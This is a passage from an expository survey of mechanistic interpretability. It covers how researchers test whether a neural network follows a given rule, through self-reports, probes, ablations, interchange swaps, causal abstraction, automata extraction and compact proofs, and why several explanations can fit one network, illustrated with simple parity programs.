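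Both methods give 95, so checking the sum could not expose the mismatch. In Quine's terms, the carrying rule fits the model's answer but does not guide the model, even though the model can state the rule. The model need not have been trying to mislead anyone. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and ordinary training does not force its explanation to match its calculation.

Training can make self-reports more accurate. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models to choose between options such as homes or loans according to randomly generated weights. For a home, the weights might set how much natural light matters relative to quiet. The models could report the weights they had learned, and training on accurate reports made their later reports more accurate. The improvement extended to decisions that the fine-tuning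 had not taught.

However, a judge could also estimate these weights from enough of the models' choices. An accurate report saves the judge this work, but it describes only which option the model will choose, not how it combines the weights. One model might calculate a total score for each home, while another compares the homes feature by feature and adds up the differences, and both could truthfully report the same weights.

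In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internals. The correct descriptions came from existing methods of reading a network's internals. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of the same kinds. A model generally learned to explain its own internals better than another model did, even a more capable one. This suggests a model can draw on information about itself that outsiders lack. But the judge can trust its reports no more than the methods that supplied the training examples, and has to assume that the model's accuracy carries over to questions nobody has checked.

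### Reasoning on the page

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a judge can read these steps much as one reads the tape of a Turing machine. The comparison is imperfect because a Turing machine can keep only a fixed amount of information off the tape, whereas a large network can do a great deal of calculation between one written word and the next. The network could write "odd" or "even" after every letter of a string and still base its verdict on an internal count.

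If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, the judge cannot assume that the steps it does write produced its answer. The judge can test this by changing a written step and letting the model continue. If changing "odd" to "even" halfway through a string reverses the final verdict, the verdict depends on what the model wrote. The judge still does not know how the model worked out each entry. It might have flipped the previous one, as Program 1 would, or counted all the a's again.

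## How is a rule recovered from inside a network, and how is the claim tested?

A judge who can see inside a system can check its rule directly instead of relying on the steps the system writes down. For a small program, reading the code is enough to establish the rule. Program 1's bit starts at 0 and flips at each a and never at a b, so after any string it is 0 exactly when the number of a's is even. This argument covers every string of a's and b's, which testing could do only with a limit on the program's size or some similar assumption.

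### What reading can decide in general

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for certain properties, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has them. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose a method could decide whether any given program computes the even-a rule. For any program P and input w, we can write a program Q that first runs P on w and, if P halts, runs Program 1 on the string Q was given. So Q computes the even-a rule if P halts on w, and otherwise never answers. Applying the method to Q would therefore tell us whether P halts on w, which Turing proved no general method can do.

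Rice's theorem is about extensional properties, so it doesn't prevent a judge from reading a program's code to see whether it contains a length check. But an argument much like the proof of Rice's theorem shows that whether the check ever runs is undecidable in general.

None of this prevents success on a particular program, as the argument for Program 1 shows. A typical network is also easier to check than an arbitrary program in one respect, because it always returns an output. If its inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a judge could in principle try them all. This is easy for the networks that add modulo 59, but a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, which is too many to check.

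### Decoding, removing and swapping

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that only observe a network from methods that change something inside it. In decoding, which only observes, researchers record a network's internal values on many inputs and train a separate program, called a probe, to predict certain information from them. This supports only the claim that the information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a burst of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked inside language networks for information such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

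A probe may find information that the network never uses, and it may also compute part of the result itself. Program 3 compares its two parity bits only at the end, but a probe that compares them will recover the parity of the a's after every letter. A simpler probe that checks whether a weighted sum of values passes a threshold will fail, because no such sum separates matching bits from different ones.

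Removing a component supports the stronger claim that the output depends on it. Researchers remove a component by setting its value to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Erasing all but the last binary digit of Program 2's count changes none of its verdicts. Program 3 gives the wrong verdict on half of the strings of each length above zero if we fix its b-parity at "even", so it needs that bit.

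However, the damage does not show what the bit represents. Removing a component without causing damage can also mislead, because a second component may do the same job. Zero may also be a meaningful value. For example, setting Program 1's bit to 0 has the same effect as an even number of a's.

The judge can test what a value means by replacing it with the corresponding value from another run. Suppose Program 3 has read ab. It has stored an even parity for the length and an odd parity for the number of b's, and because these differ, it would reject the string. If the judge replaces the b-parity with the even one from a run on aa, the two parities match and the program accepts.

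Program 1 has no matching variable, since it keeps no record of the b's. But if the judge replaces its only bit with the one from aa, its answer flips too. Taking the value from the string a works better:

| Run on ab, using | Program 3, b-parity replaced | Program 1, bit replaced |
|---|---|---|
| its own value | reject | reject |
| the value from aa | accept | accept |
| the value from a | accept | reject |

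The strings ab and a both contain one a, so Program 1 holds the same bit after each, and the swap changes nothing. In Program 3 the swap makes the two parities match. A judge who knows where to find the values can therefore use this swap to tell the programs apart, which no test on strings of a's and b's can do.

Researchers use several variants of this test, including causal scrubbing, in which they make replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if their hypothesis is right. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) includes causal scrubbing in an overview of such methods.

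### Describing one program by another

The theory behind swapping, causal abstraction, treats both the network and the proposed rule as causal models. Each is a set of variables with mechanisms that compute their values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses two translations. One, τ, turns states of a detailed system N into states of a simpler description H. The other, ω, turns changes to N into changes to H. The description is correct if, for every change i that ω covers,

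τ(state of N after i) = state of H after ω(i)

In other words, changing the system and then translating must give the same result as translating and then changing the description.

Program 1 is a correct description of Program 2 in this sense. We translate a count into a bit by taking its remainder after division by 2. If we set the count to 5 and the bit to 1, the bit keeps matching the count's remainder however the string continues. Program 2 is not a correct description of Program 1, because the bit does not determine the count.

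Program 1 also describes Program 3 if we translate two matching parities as 0 and two different ones as 1. An a changes only the parity of the length, so the translated bit flips. A b changes both parities, so the translated bit stays the same. At this level of description, all three programs follow one procedure. The swap in the table works only because it goes below that level and changes one of Program 3's bits without the other. A judge who claims to have found "the rule" therefore needs to say at which level. The description holds only for strings of a's and b's, since Programs 1 and 3 treat the letter c differently.

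The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, seek explanations at the second level. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values, and not just its outputs, match the network's at each layer. The parity programs show that Marr's second level contains several levels of its own, since Program 1's bit matches Program 2's count only after we discard most of the information in the count.

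### Scoring a claim with swaps

Researchers usually check a proposed rule by comparing outputs over a set of swaps. Let Nₛ(b) be the network's answer to a base input b after the judge inserts a value from a source input s, and let Hₛ(b) be the rule's answer after the corresponding swap. If T is the set of pairs (b, s) that the judge tries,

swap accuracy = (number of pairs in T with Nₛ(b) = Hₛ(b)) / (number of pairs in T)

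*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, calls this interchange intervention accuracy and treats it as a measure of how faithfully the rule describes the network.

A perfect score can mislead because the formula compares only final answers. If a judge describes Program 1 as a counter and matches the imaginary count to the bit, every swap produces the right verdict and the score is 100%, even though Program 1 does not count.

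The result also depends on which pairs are tested, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which changes to test. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that Program 1 works like Program 3 and that its bit records the parity of the b's. Using the four two-letter strings as both bases and sources gives 16 ordered pairs, and the wrong description predicts all of them correctly. Adding the empty string and the two one-letter strings gives 49 pairs, of which the description predicts only 29 (59%) correctly. It fails whenever one string has even length and the other odd, as with ab and a.

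A variable in a network may also be spread over many units. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, therefore uses swaps that can target such a variable. The researchers apply an invertible function to the internal values, make the swap, and then undo the function. Any claim about the rule depends on the alignment they choose, and other rules might pass under other alignments.

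Training on swaps can also build a structure into a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to give the answers a chosen rule would give after each swap. In a small worked example, one training update raised swap accuracy to 100% without changing the network's ordinary behaviour, so someone observing only that behaviour would not have noticed the change.

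*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a systematic way to choose what to test. The procedure starts with a set of candidate descriptions of a system, looks for a change on which at least two disagree, makes that change to the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted change up to a set cost. If one of the original candidates was correct, all the remaining ones agree with the system on those changes, including those not tried. This is close to Budd and Angluin's idea of an adequate test set, with interventions in place of ordinary inputs.

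The researchers tested the procedure on networks that read three coloured digits, in images where ink colour always went with the digit's size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network was responding to.

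The certificate is reliable only if one of the candidates is correct. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates about changes to that unit could be wrong without any warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates, so a judge should probably make some random checks even after the procedure has finished.

### Recovering modular addition

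The best-known case of recovering a complete rule from a network is the Clock, a procedure that adds numbers by adding angles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs but took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer the rest.

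Values throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, which was the first clue to the rule. Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the network's representations of the numbers used only a handful. The five frequencies that mattered in the later parts of the network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers.

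Next, the researchers examined the matrix that turns the activity of the network's 512 hidden units into a score for each possible answer. They reproduced it almost exactly from ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The unit activity that fed each pattern closely followed cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), as the Clock requires. A sum of cos w(a + b − c) over the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

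For 433 of the 512 units, a formula built from waves of one frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's variation.

Finally, they made changes to see whether the network depended on what they had found. The table gives the network's loss, which is lower when it assigns more probability to correct answers:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
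| Keep only the ten patterns in the unit activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten patterns from the unit activity | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. It does better than it did originally when only these patterns are kept. This is strong evidence that the answers depend on these five frequencies and very little else. It is weaker evidence about how the network combines the two numbers, because the Pizza procedure also uses a few frequencies and would fail without them.

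Nanda and colleagues used the recovered rule to track the network's progress during training. They measured its loss with only the five frequencies, and its loss on the training data without them. Both measures changed steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, as the network came to rely on the frequencies even for pairs it had memorised. Over the same period, its ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came later, while training was removing what remained of the memorised answers.

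A judge with these measures could have seen the rule forming thousands of passes before it showed in the answers. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

Later researchers have extended the method to other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a model that does modular addition with images of numbers. Multiplication was harder to explain because earlier analyses had found every frequency in use and no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶,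 which leaves remainder 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the analysis again finds only a few frequencies. A judge who finds no rule in a network may therefore have described its values in the wrong terms.

### Extracting automata

Recurrent networks carry a list of numbers, their state, from one symbol to the next, so it is natural to look for a finite-state machine inside them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted an algorithm of Dana Angluin's that learns a machine by asking questions. It asks whether particular strings belong to the language, and whether a proposed machine is correct. The network can answer the first kind of question directly. To answer the second, Weiss and colleagues look at the network's states:

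1. Angluin's algorithm queries the network about various strings and proposes the smallest machine that fits the answers.
2. A second, rougher machine comes from sorting the network's states into groups and treating each group as one state. At first there is only one group.
3. The method searches for a string on which the two machines conflict, and runs the network on it.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed machine, the algorithm uses that string to make a better proposal. Otherwise the grouping is too coarse, and the method splits a group.
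5. The process ends when the machines agree or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues tested this method on seven standard languages, including the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of each. It recovered the correct machine for all seven, in less than two seconds each. An older method, which divides the range of every number in the network's state into equal intervals, worked poorly on networks of modern size. On networks that Weiss and colleagues had trained on random ten-state machines, it often produced machines with more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

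The method was more revealing when a network had learned the wrong rule. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted 25.net and 2hs.net, which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds. Another network, trained on about 44,600 strings to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, accepted an unbalanced string. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

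These errors are certain because the method confirms each one by running the network. The extracted machines are less certain, since agreement between the two machines does not prove that either matches the network. The method never recovered a rule from the email network. Its last proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

Even a perfect extraction reveals little about how the network computes its outputs. Angluin's algorithm always proposes the smallest machine that fits, so it would return the same two-state machine for a network that worked like Program 3 as for one that worked like Program 1. The method uses the network's internals to search for mistakes in the proposed machine, but the rule it returns describes only the outputs.

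Research has since moved towards recovering programs and circuits. Barez and colleagues see the search for circuits in language models as a continuation of the early work on automata. Michaud and colleagues (2024) automated the recovery of programs from small recurrent networks.

### From a mechanism to a proof

A judge who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about its answers without running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers that they had trained to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 16,777,216 possible inputs are few enough to check in full, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

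Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and the network copies the number with the most weight. For example, 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as 40.

Each proof combines a program, which calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, with a mathematical argument that this bound cannot exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

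The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 20, 50, 7, 31. The network will answer 50 if it does so on every sequence of these numbers that contains 50, ends in 31, and includes at most one of 20 and 7, because the original input is a mixture of those sequences. Many inputs share the same checks, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

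Shorter proofs also use the mechanism itself. Numbers well below the maximum get very little weight, so the proof can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Use the weighted average | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |
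| The same, without a trick for adding worst cases | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The second proof is roughly four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees almost 30 points less, although the networks are no less accurate.

The trick in the last row concerns a sum such as f(x, y) + g(y, z). A quick way to bound it is to find the smallest value of each part and add them, but the two smallest values may need different y's, which cannot occur together. If g depends mainly on y, it helps to move its average over z, written ḡ(y), into the first part:

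min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

Only a small remainder then has to take its worst value separately. Knowing which parts of the network hardly vary makes this possible and doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

The main difficulty is error that has no pattern. The mechanism never describes a network perfectly, and a proof must assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately before multiplying them, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make guarantees especially hard to prove for deep networks.

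### Proofs that judge explanations

A proof of this kind also tests the explanation behind it. This was useful for networks that learn to combine permutations, which two groups of researchers had explained differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition and concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and concluded that units respond to particular sets of permutations, such as all those that send item 2 to position 4.

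In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both accounts were incomplete. They trained 100 networks to combine pairs of permutations of five items. There are 120 such permutations, which give 14,400 pairs. In their explanation, each unit's weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations only rearrange, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A network that followed this pattern exactly would favour the correct answer by the same margin on every pair, so checking one pair would be enough.

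Real networks deviate from the pattern, and the proof has to allow for that:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised version.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

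A false explanation may produce a useless bound, but the bound cannot exceed the true accuracy. The explanation based on sets of permutations guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every pair. The difference is modest because the task is small. It would widen with more permutations, since the time to run every pair grows with the cube of their number and the proof time grows only with the square.

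The average guarantee across all 100 networks was 50.4%, because about half had a guarantee of nearly 100% and the rest had a guarantee of 0%. On inspection, many of the failures had weights that did not fit the explanation. The 55 networks without these deviations averaged 91.7%. All 100 had the properties described in the two earlier studies, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed the difference.

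Interventions had been less able to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. The earlier study of sets of permutations had changed the networks in several ways and found nothing that contradicted its explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that the explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. They conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but may give only weak evidence for it. Proofs can give strong evidence for an explanation, because a tight bound is hard to get without understanding the network, but a poor bound may only mean that the proof was too pessimistic.

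People still have to find the explanation and write the proof, and these timings don't include that work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names having to write proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

### Guarantees for language models

Researchers often interpret a large language model by studying a second network, which they train to reproduce part of the model's computation with a small number of active units, or features. They give each feature a label such as "workplace culture". Any rule they infer from the features describes the model only as well as the second network matches it.

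Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these readings are in five families of models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. For one stand-in for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 (1 means identical lists). When they paraphrased the whole sentence, it was 0.05.

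Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to bound how far a stand-in could differ from the model. Their method encloses all the synonyms of a word in one continuous region and calculates a bound that holds everywhere in it. In GPT-2, the mismatch grew in later layers, to the point where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features mean much. Retraining one stand-in to reduce this bound cut the certified mismatch by about 90%.

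Even after retraining, they could prove only two or three of the 20 strongest features stable when words were replaced with synonyms. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because the verification tools cannot yet handle the whole model.

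## Does looking inside single out one rule?

Several accounts of a network's procedure may pass every test. If so, a good score for the intended procedure is weak evidence that the network uses it. If only one account can pass, the procedure can be identified by looking inside the network. In very small networks, researchers can check how many accounts pass by trying every candidate.

### Counting every explanation

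Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. XOR is a small parity problem, because if 1 stands for a and 0 for b, the output is 1 when a two-letter string has an odd number of a's. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if the first check passes and the second fails. It could also check whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check passes.

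Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways, because researchers usually work in one of two directions.

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They ran every possible circuit (here, any subset of the units and connections that links input to output) with the rest of the network removed. They kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly, then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total.
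- **From algorithm to network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, using swaps as the test. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one perfect match by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

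These totals overstate the problem. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, as do two placements of the same algorithm. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own may also not be the part the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. But the finding that two different algorithms both got perfect swap scores in the same network is harder to dismiss. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

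Méloux and colleagues also question whether uniqueness matters. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, but a judge who has to decide whether the network uses a particular procedure cannot accept an explanation on that basis alone.

### Which neurons are responsible?

Researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons, although nobody can list every explanation of a language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model. The model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar".

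Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer in this example is France. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

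Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in one model. So the claim that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer is too specific.

This does not show that the model has two procedures. The neurons' effects roughly added up, as they would if each neuron pushed the model slightly towards the same answer. Two separate subsets could then each be enough to produce that answer while belonging to one mechanism.

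Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can seem more informative than it is. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

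### When the map can be anything

To swap a variable that is spread over many units, researchers have to choose an invertible map of the network's values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the swap test becomes empty if any such map is allowed. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
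2. No two inputs produce the same values in any layer, so each layer preserves full information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The parity programs show how such a map can mislead. Suppose a network stores the whole string and never computes the parity of the b's, but a judge wants to show that it works like Program 3, which does compute it. The judge chooses a map that rewrites each internal state as a pair containing the parity of the b's and the string, so ab becomes (odd, ab). The judge then replaces the parity in this pair with the parity from aa, which gives (even, ab).

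No real string produces this pair, because ab has one b, so the judge can translate the pair back into any unused state. The judge picks a state from which the network accepts, because Program 3 accepts after the same swap. If the judge does this for every mismatched pair, the network gets a perfect score as an example of Program 3. The judge can work out the parity from the state because of the second assumption, and states with the required outputs exist because of the third. When the pair matches a real string, the network gives the right answer because of the fifth assumption.

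This trick does not work on Program 1, because its single bit does not preserve the string. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for real networks. They prove that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory.

They also trained such maps. One task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm used one intermediate variable for the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, it perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

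The maps did not always succeed. On a simpler task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. In the sentence task, the score was also low when the test sentences contained names the map had not been trained on. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### What would justify a simpler map?

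One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which multiply the values by fixed numbers and add the results. The theorem does not apply to these. In the sentence task, the linear map's score also rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linearity, and they recommend deciding case by case.

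Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to an older dispute. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. Geiger and colleagues accept even an unrestricted map as a minimal kind of implementation, because it gives control over the network's outputs, but they deny that every such map provides a good explanation.

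On their view, a restriction is justified if it helps predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further learning. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has a general procedure for this, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that covers only the original pictures leaves out that procedure. By this standard, a map that fails on new names is poor, however well it scores on the old ones.

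This gives some support for using linear maps but doesn't require them. The next part of a network can probably use information easily when it is in linear form. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task. But small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that concepts in real networks seldom become perfectly linear.

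Even a linear map can create a variable that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such variables parasites. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by some method that involves no carrying, and stores the answer as t. It also stores a number c, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, but never uses it. A judge who thinks the network carries can choose this map:

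u = c

w = t − 10c

To undo the map, the judge sets c = u and t = w + 10u. For 27 + 64, the network has c = 1 and t = 91, so u = 1 and w = 81. For 18 + 11, u = 0. If the judge replaces the first sum's u with this 0 and undoes the map, t becomes 81. The school method gives the same result for 27 + 64 if we forget to carry the 1. The swap works for every pair of sums, but only because the map connects c to the answer.

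The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of such sums right. A linear map made the model's answers change as if it had a carry variable. But when they removed the two directions the map relied on, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need those directions, although other parts of the model may have compensated. They also found a linear map for an absurd rule, in which "man" calls for "is" and "woman" calls for "are".

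A judge therefore needs more than a limit on the map. Further checks include removing the supposed variable and predicting the network's behaviour on new kinds of input.

### Would two analysts agree?

Non-uniqueness matters in practice if analysts who make reasonable choices reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026) tested whether this happens in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the same kind of sentence completion as the mango example. The motive was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would write an incompatible one.

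Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to score a connection's importance, how to disable the rest of the network and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold for success. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about its size and which layers it mainly used.

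If N combinations produce claims, and n₁, n₂, … are the numbers that produce each different claim, the chance that two of them disagree is

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41.1% of the total, was that the model used a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it used a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

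Mahale calls these two claims contradictory. However, they describe circuits of very different sizes, and the strongest few connections could lie in late layers even if most of the useful ones lie in early layers. Much of the disagreement does come from size:

| Pairs compared | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
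| Same circuit size, claims about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

At a fixed size, the circuits were more stable than random ones, so the methods find something real about the model. But the 27.5% average includes the largest circuits, with 5,000 connections or more, which all led to the same claim. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. Pairs of random circuits disagreed more often than this up to 200 connections and less often from 500 to 2,000, where random circuits touch so many parts of the model that they nearly always lead to the same claim.

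The surviving combinations are also unbalanced. Just over half use one measure of success, because most circuits judged by the other measures failed. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned to test a second model but had not yet run it.

### Do different circuits mean different procedures?

Analysts could also find different circuits that describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, producing D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data.

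Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. Connections found for only one group of tokens still helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between runs on rare and common tokens also worked.

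To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected different circuits and different computations. In the language models, by contrast, the method seems to have picked different subsets of one redundant mechanism.

Mahale argues that this cannot explain the disagreement in GPT-2. Two circuits for the same computation should succeed and fail on the same examples, but agreement between Mahale's circuits was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so some comparisons involve circuits that hardly do the task. But agreement was also close to chance among circuits that were right about 95% of the time. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed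 the inputs but not the method, while Mahale also changed the method.

### Comparing networks without naming the rule

A judge may not need a full description of the procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask only whether two networks share one. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test works as follows:

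1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the first network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Closeness depends on how well a linear transformation turns one set of values into the other. Score 1 if its own variant is at least as close, and 0 otherwise.
3. Do the same for the second network.
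4. Repeat n times with new variants and add up the scores to get s.

The final measure of agreement is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share a procedure, each should look like a variant of the other. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so s/n and agreement are both about 1. If they use different procedures, each network should always be closer to its own variants, so s/n is 2 and agreement is 0.

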